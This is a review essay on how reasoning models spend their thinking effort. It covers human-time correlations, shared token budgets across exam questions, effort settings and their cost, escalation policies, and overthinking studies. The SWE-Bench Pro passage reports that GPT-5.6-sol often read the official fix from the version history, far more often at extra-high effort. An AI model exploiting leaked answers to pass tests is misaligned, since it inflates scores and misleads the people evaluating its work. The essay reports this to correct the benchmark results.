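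### What imitation fails to copy

In distillation, developers train one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the reasoning traces of a stronger one. Comparing the two models can test whether long demonstrations are enough to produce the match. Hu and Wang cite a 2026 study by Yueqing Hu and other colleagues in which the average correlation with human effort was 0.64 for teachers trained by reinforcement learning and 0.34 for their distilled students. The students still wrote long traces that looked like reasoning.

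This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. The teachers wrote more on problems that people find hard, so the students learned from the kind of data that is supposed to create the pattern. If copying were sufficient, the students' correlation should have stayed near 0.64.

The drop may occur because imitation only trains a student to continue the teacher's text. When the student makes a mistake of its own, the demonstrations don't show how much more work it should do. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own attempts, so it favors extra length where that leads to right answers. The students may also find different problems hard, in which case a good policy for them would match people less well. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but either way reinforcement learning seems to do more than reproduce the lengths of the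 demonstrations.

### Stories with the middle missing

A model might identify hard problems by their form. For instance, it could learn to write more for the harder types of syllogism. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to remove this shortcut by using problems about the best explanation for an event.

Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two candidates for what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something look like part of the act. The candidates are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct. The two candidates in each item differed in length by at most one word.

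Arthur timed 120 people, each on a quarter of the items, and compared their times with the traces of seven reasoning models. Longer items took people much longer, so Arthur removed the effect of item length from both measures. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. Even the highest accounted for only about 35% of the predictable variation in the human times, which were noisy.

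Single runs understate the match somewhat. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with random sampling, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training for reasoning, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. R1, which is built on V3, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. So some of the match could come from training on ordinary text. People presumably write more when two explanations are nearly equally good, because there is more to say about each. Arthur's items remove the formal cues to difficulty, but a model can still learn that close calls go with long discussions.

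Arthur also ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort. As in Hu and Wang's experiment, the correlation with human times was about the same at both levels (0.34 and 0.30). But high effort raised accuracy from 54% to 69% on the 52 items that people found hardest, with no such gain on the easiest items. The correlation with human times therefore did not reflect the benefit of high effort on hard items.

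### Persisting where people give up

People generally work longer on harder problems, but they abandon problems that seem hopeless, as a resource-rational policy would. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed de Varda and colleagues' data to see which attempts at a given problem last longest.

On the ARC puzzles, successful human attempts took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while failed model traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the 26% figure compares different models on the same puzzle. The models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30).

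Some of the people who failed had evidently given up. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more phrases like "wait" and "hmm" than their successful traces of similar length.

The four models with enough data failed on 80% to 95% of the puzzles for which Wang could score an answer. They wrote their longest traces where they succeeded least, although on some other puzzles models write less as the problem gets very hard. Wang suggests that the models may keep treating another step as promising for longer than people do, or that training may have rewarded features of long answers for their own sake.

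R1's persistence may have a simpler explanation. Its training reward didn't depend on length, so it had no incentive to stop before the output limit, whereas people give up time with every minute they continue. In that case, R1's persistence would suit its reward but not a user who pays by the token. These data can't settle the question, because a long attempt that failed may still have been worth trying at the time.

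The contrast with people also varies by task. It had the same direction on short puzzles about physical and social situations. On a set of relational reasoning problems, however, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analyzed them separately. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that set, so the estimates for models are fragile.

### Testing pairs or crossing them out

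A model can also adapt by changing its method. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, designed a task with two natural methods to test whether models pick the more efficient one.

The model sees several trials, each listing which variables were on or off and whether the outcome was 1 or 0. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a known rule, such as AND, and the model has to find them. It can test one pair at a time against every trial, which requires little memory. Or it can go through the trials and cross out the pairs that each one rules out, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. The 3,000 items covered ten rules, 3 to 16 variables, and zero to five trials beyond the minimum needed.

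The models mostly tested pairs when there were very few variables, and shifted toward elimination as the number grew. The shift was weaker in DeepSeek's models when the rule was XOR (the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is on) or its opposite, XNOR. Qwen's models hardly used elimination for those rules.

Hu and colleagues argue that a resource-rational agent would do this, because elimination removes candidates quickly under AND and slowly under XOR. Counting the remaining pairs suggests a slightly different reason. Suppose there are 16 variables, which make 120 pairs, and eight of the variables are on in some trial. Under AND, an outcome of 1 rules out the eight variables that were off and leaves 28 pairs. The same outcome under XOR leaves 64 pairs and doesn't rule out any variable.

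But AND trials usually come out 0, which rules out few pairs. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, an XOR trial leaves about 60 pairs on average, compared with about 77 for an AND trial. Testing pairs may still be more sensible than elimination under XOR, because the remaining pairs don't reduce to a shorter list of variables and so are hard to keep track of.

The paper's larger conclusion is that resource rationality emerges when models get room to reason, even without any reward for saving computation. The experiment doesn't support this, because it varied only the problems. It never varied the penalty for using tokens or how much room the models had to reason, so it provides no evidence that such a penalty affected the choice of method. The paper also infers how demanding each method is from general considerations about memory instead of measuring it in the models.

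A learned template would produce the same shift. People writing out solutions tend to check candidates one by one when there are few and cross them out when there are many, because this saves work. A model trained on their solutions could pick up the habit without weighing how much work each method takes. The ordinary chat versions of the models made the same shift as the reasoning versions, as we would expect if the habit came from shared training text.

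The statistics also fit this reading. On a scale where 0 means no explanatory power, the number of possible pairs alone scored 0.147 in predicting which method a model would use. Adding the number of trials raised the score only to 0.152, and allowing the two to interact raised it to 0.160. A measure of how much information the trials contained relative to the number of pairs scored 0.032 by itself. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the number of pairs, which the model can read directly from the prompt, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation is probably labeling noise, since another language model classified the methods and agreed with human labels 86% of the time in a check of 100 examples.

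R1's reward had no length penalty, but training may still have discouraged long computations, because every attempt had a maximum length and a method that ran past it would have received no reward. Hu and colleagues also suggest that models may write longer traces because they have trouble keeping track of many things at once, not because they are deliberately allocating resources.

### A policy can fit without weighing

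A model that writes more tokens on harder problems is much better than one that gives every problem the same number, but correlation with human time doesn't measure the overall level of effort. Suppose three problems take people 5, 25 and 125 seconds, and the best traces for some user would be 200, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. A model that writes 20, 100 and 500 tokens stops far too early on all three, but its token counts still correlate perfectly with human time. The correlation would also be perfect if the model wrote ten times too many tokens on each problem.

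Using the right amount of thinking at every difficulty also doesn't show that the model weighs the benefits of more thinking against its drawbacks. Training could have already settled that tradeoff and left the model with a rule that links features of a problem to amounts of thinking. Such a rule can even be bounded-optimal. The distillation result makes it plausible that reinforcement learning builds such a rule from the model's own successes and failures.

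The same problem arises in studies of people. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found signs that players' thinking times respond to both the benefits and the drawbacks of further thought, which is a stricter standard than thinking longer about harder positions. The results don't show whether players estimate these benefits and drawbacks or use rules of thumb that have a similar effect.

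A compiled policy and one that weighs each case can behave identically on the training tasks. Their behavior should differ when the problem stays the same but the length penalty changes to one not used in training, because only the second policy would be expected to adjust. Adjusting to a familiar penalty is weaker evidence that a model weighs each case. If developers train a model at low, medium and high effort with a different length penalty for each, it can learn three habits and switch between them according to the effort setting.

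## Does effort respond to stakes, shared budgets and effort settings?

Point values and shared budgets are a harder test of a stopping policy than a familiar effort setting, because a model trained on one question at a time never had to give up one question to work on another.

Suppose question i is worth vᵢ points, pᵢ(nᵢ) is the chance of getting it right after nᵢ tokens, and all the questions share B tokens. The best division of the budget maximizes

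Σ vᵢ · pᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ ≤ B

If each extra token helps less than the one before, every question that gets tokens should get them until

vᵢ · pᵢ′(nᵢ) = λ

Here pᵢ′ is how much one more token raises the chance of a right answer, and λ is the number of points that token would earn on another question. The Go program made the same trade-off when it saved simulations for later moves. Doubling a question's points doubles the left side, so that question should get more tokens. Adding worthwhile questions without increasing a tight budget raises λ, so each of the other questions should get fewer.

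Many problems give no partial credit, so dividing a shared budget among them is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses what to pack when not everything fits. Suppose 5,000 tokens must cover three questions. The first is worth 5 points and takes 4,000 tokens, the second is worth 10 and takes 3,000, and the third is worth 8 and takes 2,000. Working in order earns 5 points and leaves too few tokens for either of the other questions. Skipping the first question earns 18. If the first question were worth 20 points, it would be best to attempt only that one. Since only the points differ between the two cases, an agent that ignores them can't choose correctly in both.

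### Twenty questions, one allowance

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition math problems. The prompt showed every question, its points and the total token budget, and the model could work in any order and skip or revisit questions. It wrote one reasoning trace for the whole exam, with a hard cutoff at the budget, and then gave its answers, which did not count toward the budget. The researchers ran five open models themselves (two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and three from the Qwen3 family) and also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro.

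To measure effort, they assigned the text after each question label, such as "Q3", to that question. They counted a question as worked on if it got at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches of the trace. The correlations below are averages over all seven models.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
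| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Solving order and position | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Share of questions worked on (five open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly answered the exam questions in the printed order and used fewer tokens on later ones, and this decline was steeper in longer exams. They used more tokens on harder questions, but the difference shrank as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues infer that the models react to difficulty while working on a problem and don't plan for it.

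A perfect allocator would also do some of this. When more questions share a budget, it should work on a smaller fraction of them, and the open models did raise the number they worked on from 4.0 to 8.1. Working in order is also reasonable if all questions are worth the same and the model can't tell which ones need little work.

The weak response to points is much harder to justify. In that condition, each question had a random value from 1 to 15 points, unrelated to its difficulty. An agent that could answer only eight of 20 questions could pick the eight most valuable without estimating difficulty. Those would be worth about 12 points each on average, compared with 8 for questions picked without regard to points.

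### Did they pick the right questions?

For the knapsack comparison, Fan and colleagues measured how many tokens each question takes by having each model answer it alone with up to 40,960 tokens. They then divided the question's points by the tokens used. If the model got the question wrong, they set its value to zero. A good allocator would work mostly on the questions with the most points per token.

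In ten-question exams with random points and the easy questions first, 59% of the questions that models worked on were among the best by this measure, the same share as expected by chance, while 76% were among the earliest in the exam. Models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed with the large allowance.

This measure is noisy because it uses a single solo attempt, and noise would push the overlap toward chance even for a good allocator. The measure also wouldn't count a question solved in one pass of 150 tokens as worked on, although it would be an excellent choice. A model also can't predict with certainty that it will fail a question. But noise doesn't explain why the overlap was below chance (47% against 53%) when all questions had equal points.

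Reordering the questions gives clearer evidence. Working in order was close to the best policy when the easy questions came first and were worth the most. When the same exams put the hard, low-value questions first, the two DeepSeek V4 models still largely followed the printed order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points.

The open models did better here than the paper's summary suggests. With the hard questions printed first, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's solving order and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions were worth more, 0.26 when all questions were worth the same, and −0.25 when easy questions were worth more. In the last case, it tended to start with the easy, high-value questions and scored about as well as when they were printed first. All five open models followed the printed order least closely in that condition. So point values can affect the order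 in which models work, at least when they line up closely with difficulty.

Fan and colleagues also tried adding advice to the prompt. Telling the models to plan how to use their budget raised the share of questions that the open models worked on from 40% to 54% in the longest exams. A hint that they could skip questions helped at most about half as much, and a hint to recheck answers didn't help. But the planning advice didn't direct the extra effort toward valuable questions, and the correlation between effort and points in the open models fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

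For comparison, the researchers also asked each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the budget. In five-question exams, the models scored 2.6 points higher when they divided the budget themselves. In 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower when they divided it themselves, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also remove the distraction of 19 other questions, so poor allocation may not account for the whole difference.

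The pattern was even stronger when the task was to predict what short programs return. Solving order followed the printed order almost perfectly (0.99), and effort was nearly unrelated to points (0.02).

### A policy for one question at a time

Fan and colleagues conclude that the models can put a lot of effort into a question but can't select the questions that are worth the effort. The models' policy is plainly poor for taking these exams, though it may have been a good one for training.

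DeepSeek-R1 trained on separate questions, so tokens left over from one couldn't help with another. Within the output limit, λ (the value of saving a token) was therefore zero, and point values never affected the reward. Two of the seven models learned from R1's traces, and the others may have had similar training. On this reading, the model continues as if λ were still zero, even though the exam's questions share a token budget. A wrong λ can also make a model stop too early, but here the model gives up too late on the first questions, and the cutoff then ends its work on the rest.

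The prompt's wording may have contributed. It ended with "Think through each question carefully to maximize your total score", even though the best strategy for the exam was to skip questions.

These two readings are compatible, but they predict different results from training on whole exams. This practice should help a lot if the models never had a reason to ration effort, but little if they lack the ability to compare questions.

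### Can a model tell how many tokens it has used?

A third possibility is that the models would ration their tokens if they could count them. The exam prompt stated the budget once and gave no running total. *BudgetThinker* (2025) found that a model kept to stated limits poorly without special training, and much better after training with tokens that mark the remaining budget. A model trained by an earlier method, ThinkPrune, kept within limits more often but tended to leave much of its budget unused. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise reports that models don't reliably keep to a token budget even when the prompt states it explicitly.

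Not knowing its token count could explain why a model runs out of tokens halfway through an exam, but not why it ignores how many points each question is worth. Someone taking a timed exam without a clock has even more reason to do the 15-point questions first.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested how well models plan when they don't have to count tokens as they work. It gave 20 models, in 30 configurations, pools of about 30 problems and a token budget equal to half of what the same model had used to attempt them all. Before starting, the model had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and how many tokens each would need. The study scored this plan against the model's recorded attempts. A score of 0 matches attempting the problems in random order, and 1 matches a planner that knows every outcome and token count in advance.

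The plans scored 0.10 on average when the token allocations were only advisory. When the allocations were binding, so that a problem earned nothing unless its allocation covered the recorded attempt, the average fell to −0.60. In the half-budget plans, 80% of the chosen problems had too small an allocation, typically by a factor of four. Splitting the budget evenly among the problems the model had chosen, instead of using its estimates, recovered 57% of the difference between the two scoring rules.

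Binding allocations still scored below zero in 66 of 71 cases when the pools contained only problems the model had already solved, so difficulty in predicting failure wasn't the main cause.

The binding score is harsh, because a model told it has 500 tokens might write a shorter solution than its recorded one. To check this, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models their own allocations and had them solve the problems again. The models stayed within the allocations on only 6% to 37% of problems, although their accuracy rose somewhat. So the models had underestimated how much they would write, and telling them their allocations usually didn't shorten their solutions enough to fit.

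It is unclear whether revising the plan along the way is a good remedy. In a small trial, three models could replan after every problem. Two scored higher with replanning and one scored lower, but replanning used about three times as many tokens as solving the problems. This is an extreme case of the old objection that metareasoning itself uses computation.

Every problem in *TRIAGE* was worth one point, so the study didn't test whether effort responds to stakes. Its results indicate that a false belief about token use is a likely cause of bad allocation, along with any habits the models learned from single questions.

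### Training on whole exams

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on exams of three math problems that shared a budget of 1,024 tokens. The problems ranged from grade-school to competition level, and the model had to take them in the given order but could skip any. In the first stage, it learned by imitation to either skip each problem or predict, before solving it, whether the solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. Problems it had repeatedly failed served as examples of what to skip. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded each right answer whose predicted length was also right.

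On exams with the hardest problem early and a budget of 512 tokens, the original model averaged 0.15 correct answers out of three. The first stage of training raised this to 0.81 and the second to 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has over 400 times as many parameters, averaged 0.49 when it was told to budget its tokens but had no such training.

Much of the improvement probably doesn't come from better allocation. With 4,096 tokens, when the budget should seldom matter, the trained model still got 38% of the answers right, compared with 21% for the original. The gap was about 16 percentage points with that budget and 26 with 512 tokens, so perhaps 10 of the 26 points come from better allocation. The effect of question order is stronger evidence of better allocation. With 512 tokens, moving the hard problems to the front reduced the original model's score by 73% but the trained model's by only 14%.

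In a simpler training run, Zhao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and the length predictions, and rewarded only right answers on whole exams with the 1,024-token cutoff. On hard-first exams with that budget, the score rose from 0.49 to 1.15, slightly better than the full method's 1.12. Putting several questions under one limit was enough to teach the model to get through them. This supports the reading that ordinary training does little to reward rationing tokens.

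But when the budget fell to 512 tokens, the simpler version scored only 0.51, against 0.93 for the full method, and hard-first order again halved its score. The prompt stated the new budget, so a model that balanced its token use against the remaining questions could have adjusted. The simpler version seems to have learned behavior specific to the 1,024-token budget. The version that predicted its solution lengths transferred better, perhaps because those predictions remain useful when the budget changes.

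None of these studies trained a model on questions with different stated values, so they don't test whether training would teach a model to respond to stakes. Zhao and colleagues rescored the finished exams with three points for the hardest problems and one for the easiest, and their method still did well, but the model had never seen those points.

### What a higher effort setting buys

Unlike point values, effort settings are signals that developers deliberately train or build into their models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The tests covered competition math, graduate-level science questions, and two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench (working at a command line) and SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software).

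They call reasoning effort a credence good, economists' term for a service, such as a car repair, whose necessity the buyer can't judge even afterwards. A user who gets a right answer at high effort doesn't find out whether low effort would have been enough.

On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting tested. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning, but the agent also made an average of 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7, and each call reprocessed the growing history.

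Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Waiting can cost a user more than the bill for running the agent. Sun and colleagues estimate that waiting made up 58% to 98% of the total cost on agent tasks, valuing the user's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and assuming that the user does nothing else meanwhile. A long run therefore costs far more for someone who watches the screen than for someone who leaves the agent running overnight.

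Higher effort usually solved more tasks, but some tasks solved at a lower setting failed at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, when effort went from high to extra high, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. This is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at each setting, it will succeed at the lower and fail at the higher 16% of the time by chance. In data with four runs per task, the researchers found that such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict.

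Some of the apparent gains from higher effort were also misleading. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the software's version history often contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59.1% at both settings.

### A ceiling in one study, a multiplier in another

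Sun and colleagues describe effort as something like a fixed multiplier on computation. Hu and Wang had concluded that effort acts as a ceiling, because changing it barely affected how much the GPT-OSS models wrote.

Hu and Wang counted reasoning tokens on short tasks such as sums, where there is little more to write once the answer is clear. Sun and colleagues instead measured cost in dollars, and their agents could always run another check or open another file. On both sets of agent tasks, agents checked their own work more at higher effort, whether or not the run succeeded.

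Effort settings also work differently across models. According to Sun and colleagues, the GPT-OSS models learned to follow effort keywords in the prompt, while Qwen3 enforces its thinking budgets by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek V4 learned from specialist models trained with different length penalties. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with a numerical effort value and a penalty on each token. Interrupting the reasoning sets a ceiling on its length, while lowering the penalty per token should make a model write more, so neither a ceiling nor a per-token penalty is likely to describe the settings in every model.

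"Multiplier" is also a loose description, since the increase varied widely between models and tasks. A large increase on easy tasks can also be rational. Suppose each block of reasoning halves the remaining chance of error, which starts at 8% on an easy task and 64% on a hard one. If a block is worthwhile only if it removes at least 3 percentage points of error, the best policy uses one block on the easy task and four on the hard one. If a higher effort setting lowers that threshold to 0.3 points, the best policy uses four blocks and seven. Effort on the easy task quadruples, even though the answer was already 96% likely to be right after one block.

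The model also can't predict which tasks it would solve at every setting. Researchers can identify them only after seeing all the results, so the extra tokens look more wasteful than they did at the time. A real test of calibration would compare the extra tokens with the gain in accuracy over all tasks of a recognizable kind. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that accuracy gained per token falls as effort rises. High effort was still worthwhile on competition math, but it added little on a test that depends more on recalling facts.

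### Start low, escalate after a failure

Letting the model choose its own setting for each task could avoid the waste. Sun and colleagues tried this by asking the model for the lowest setting at which it expected to succeed. Its choices were not consistently better than random ones, which fits the poor forecasts in *TRIAGE*.

A cruder rule worked better. It runs the task at the lowest effort that includes reasoning, checks the result, and tries again at the highest effort only if the check fails. Let c_L and c_H be the average bills for a low and a high run, and p_L the chance that the low run succeeds. If failures are no more expensive than other tasks, the average bill is

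c_L + (1 − p_L) · c_H

The expected cost of escalation is less than c_H whenever p_L is greater than c_L / c_H. If a low run costs 40% as much as a high one and succeeds 76% of the time, escalation should save about 36%. GPT-5.6-sol has roughly these figures on Terminal-Bench, but escalation saved only 17%, presumably because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the expensive ones.

Compared with always using the highest setting, escalation produced a median saving across models of 25% on the math problems, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it made four models cheaper to run and four more expensive. Escalation matched or beat the highest setting's success rate everywhere because the researchers calculated its results from recorded runs and counted a success whenever either the low or the high run had succeeded.

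The comparison is fairer when every policy gets two tries. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two low-effort tries, at an average of $1.69 per task. Escalation solved 76.8% for $3.80, and two extra-high-effort tries solved 79.9% for $6.04. Moving from two low-effort tries to escalation costs about $12 per additional task solved, and moving from escalation to two extra-high-effort tries costs about $73. Ignoring waiting time, escalation is the best of the three policies if a solved task is worth between about $12 and $73.

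The rule makes sense in terms of the value of computation, because a failed check shows that the current answer is worthless and greatly raises the possible gain from more work, while a passed check shows that there is nothing left to gain. Its weakness is that it needs a reliable check. For the math and science questions, the researchers used the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. Programmers often have tests to run, but passing them doesn't guarantee that the work is right.

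### When the developer changes the price

A model can also start putting in less effort without learning anything. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explained why users of its coding agent had complained that Claude was getting worse. Two of the three causes were changes to how much effort the product requested from the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after the company made the setting more visible. Some users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on April 7, calling the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff".

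On April 16, the company added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. When it later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

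The remaining cause was a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It made Claude forgetful and repetitive, which users could easily have mistaken for carelessness.

In the exam studies, the penalty for length changed and the models behaved much as before. Here the models responded to the change, but Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted. It fixed both mistakes without retraining, by changing one setting and deleting one instruction. An outsider can't tell whether a shorter or sloppier answer comes from training, a default setting or a line in a hidden prompt. Even Anthropic, which had access to all three, needed weeks to separate the causes.

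## Would the answer have been better if the model had gone on?

Forced continuation is one form of a broader continuation test. Researchers take a partial reasoning trace and compare the answer the model gives immediately with the answer it gives after reasoning further. They then divide the difference in accuracy over many traces by the number of extra tokens to get the accuracy gained per extra token.

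Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give the value of continuing as

Φ − π − λ · K

Here π is the chance that the model would be right if it answered now, and Φ is the chance that its final answer would be right if it continued. K is the expected number of extra tokens, and λ is the penalty for each one, as a fraction of the value of a right answer. The formula estimates the value of computation (VOC) at the stopping point. The estimate may be too low because it assumes that the model will continue to its usual ending, even if stopping earlier would be better.

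In an invented example, a model has written 1,000 tokens on each of 200 problems, and 120 of its answers are right if it stops there. If it writes 500 more tokens on each, it corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 4 right ones wrong, so 128 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, or 0.8 points per 100 extra tokens. If saving 500 tokens is worth 0.02 of a right answer to the user, continuing has a net value of 0.04 − 0.02 = +0.02 right answers per problem, and the model stopped too early. If saving them is worth 0.05, the net value is −0.01, and the model was right to stop.

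Whether continuing seems to help can depend on which problems are included. Continuing raises accuracy by 15 points on the 80 problems the model first got wrong and lowers it by 3.3 points on the 120 it first got right, so the average has to cover both groups.

A model overthinks when it continues past the point where more tokens are worth the compute, and underthinks when it stops before that point. Even a calibrated policy will make both errors on individual problems, but it shouldn't err in one direction on average across a group of problems that the model can recognize. If running longer on such a group were worth the extra compute on average, a policy that did so would serve the user better. The same is true of stopping earlier, if the compute saved outweighed the loss in answer quality.

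### Cutting traces short

Most experiments cut a trace before the model would have ended it, so they test for overthinking. Zhou and Rong's team used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found 379 places, all within the first 2,048 tokens of a trace, where the model already had the right answer to a math problem. They let the model continue four times from each place, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

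Since every starting answer was right, continuing could not raise accuracy. The result therefore corresponds to the 3.3-point loss in the example and doesn't estimate the VOC over all stops. The average also describes few individual problems well, because all four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, only 48% of the new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98% elsewhere.

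*VERS* (2026) reports a test that didn't depend on the answer being right. On 387 questions, the researchers waited until the model's answer had settled, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Letting the model continue as usual used 2,388 more tokens and gave 53.2% accuracy, 3.9 points higher than closing the trace at once. Continuing gained about 1.6 points per 1,000 tokens, so it is worthwhile only if 1,000 tokens are worth less than about 1.6% of the value of a right answer.

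Adjusting the model's internal activations also shortened the remaining reasoning. Accuracy was then 53.0% with only 588 more tokens. So the model had useful work left after its answer settled, but it normally took about four times as many tokens as it needed. A test that only compares stopping with continuing as usual would not detect the excess tokens.

### Falling curves and lucky peaks

Graphs of accuracy against length can make overthinking look worse than it is. A common kind shows the accuracy of the traces still running at each length. If three of four running traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the running traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

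Zhou and colleagues found that the accuracy curves in their data fall because traces that finish, which are mostly right, are no longer counted. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's running traces fell by 8.3 points. The traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but losing the finished traces lowered the curve by 16.8. In six models from three families, the answers of the traces still running stayed as good or improved on average.

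In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by following each trace from start to finish. They gave 963 math, science and programming questions to six models and collected 16 traces per question from each model. They then cut each trace at intervals of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9.0 points below the peak.

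Part of that drop is luck, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly stays at 50% throughout a trace with 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut would score about 73% by chance, so accuracy would seem to drop by 23 points. In the researchers' own check, using only four answers per cut raised the average drop from 9.0 to 11.1 points, so using more than 16 would probably bring it below 9.0.

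The drop also varied by subject. It was 1.8 points on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and 17.0 on graduate-level science questions. The science questions are multiple choice, so a model can easily reach the right option partway through and then abandon it. The math figure agrees with Zhou and Rong's data. There, using the answer key to stop every trace at its best point gained only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a larger one.

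Guan and colleagues used the same kind of hindsight to calculate the fewest tokens each way of ending reasoning would need to match the accuracy of full traces. Choosing for each question whether to reason at all would take 71.4% of the usual tokens. Setting a separate cap for each question would take 35.0%, and choosing a stopping point for each trace would take 14.2%. They also tested one published method of each type, and all three fell well short of these savings.

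The 14.2% isn't a fair standard for a stopping policy, because it relies on hindsight that no real policy has.

### One answer or the most common of many

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning, using several length penalties and other controls to produce versions that wrote more or less. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On a 2024 math competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a length penalty was right 19.5% of the time with over 12,000. The best length also depends on what the user does with the answers.

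They also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. By that measure, accuracy kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single answers leveled off or fell. An invented set of ten problems shows how this can happen:

| | Medium traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose most common answer is right | 6 | 8 |
| Chance that one answer is right on those problems | 90% | 60% |
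| Chance that one answer is right on the others | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 58% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 60% | 80% |

Long traces make the right answer the most common answer on two more problems, but they also make the answers vary more. Nohara and colleagues measured this variation as the share of answers that differ from the most common one. It increased with length in the versions with the longest outputs.

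Someone who asks once should therefore prefer the medium traces, while someone who asks many times and takes the most common answer should prefer the long ones, if the gain justifies the compute needed for many long traces. No single stopping point is best for both, and the model's input usually doesn't indicate which kind of user it has.

Each length came from a separately trained version of the model, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if the same model continued its answer. Training may have changed how the models reasoned as well as when they stopped. The peak also didn't appear for Qwen3-1.7B, whose version without a penalty did as well as the best penalized one, or slightly better.

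### Abandoning a line of thought

In research on reasoning models, underthinking often has a narrower meaning. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) defines it as abandoning a promising line of reasoning too soon, even if the model then tries another. A long trace can therefore contain a lot of underthinking. Models similar to OpenAI's o1 used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. The paper attributes the extra length to the switching, but the difficulty of the problems could alone account for both.

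*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to show that models lose accuracy when they abandon promising lines of thought. When a model wrote a phrase such as "Alternatively", a second model scored the line of thought the first was leaving. If the score was high, the program went back and inserted a prompt to explore that line further. Accuracy on a 2025 math competition rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for QwQ-32B, and from 30.0% to 53.3% for a distilled model with 7 billion parameters.

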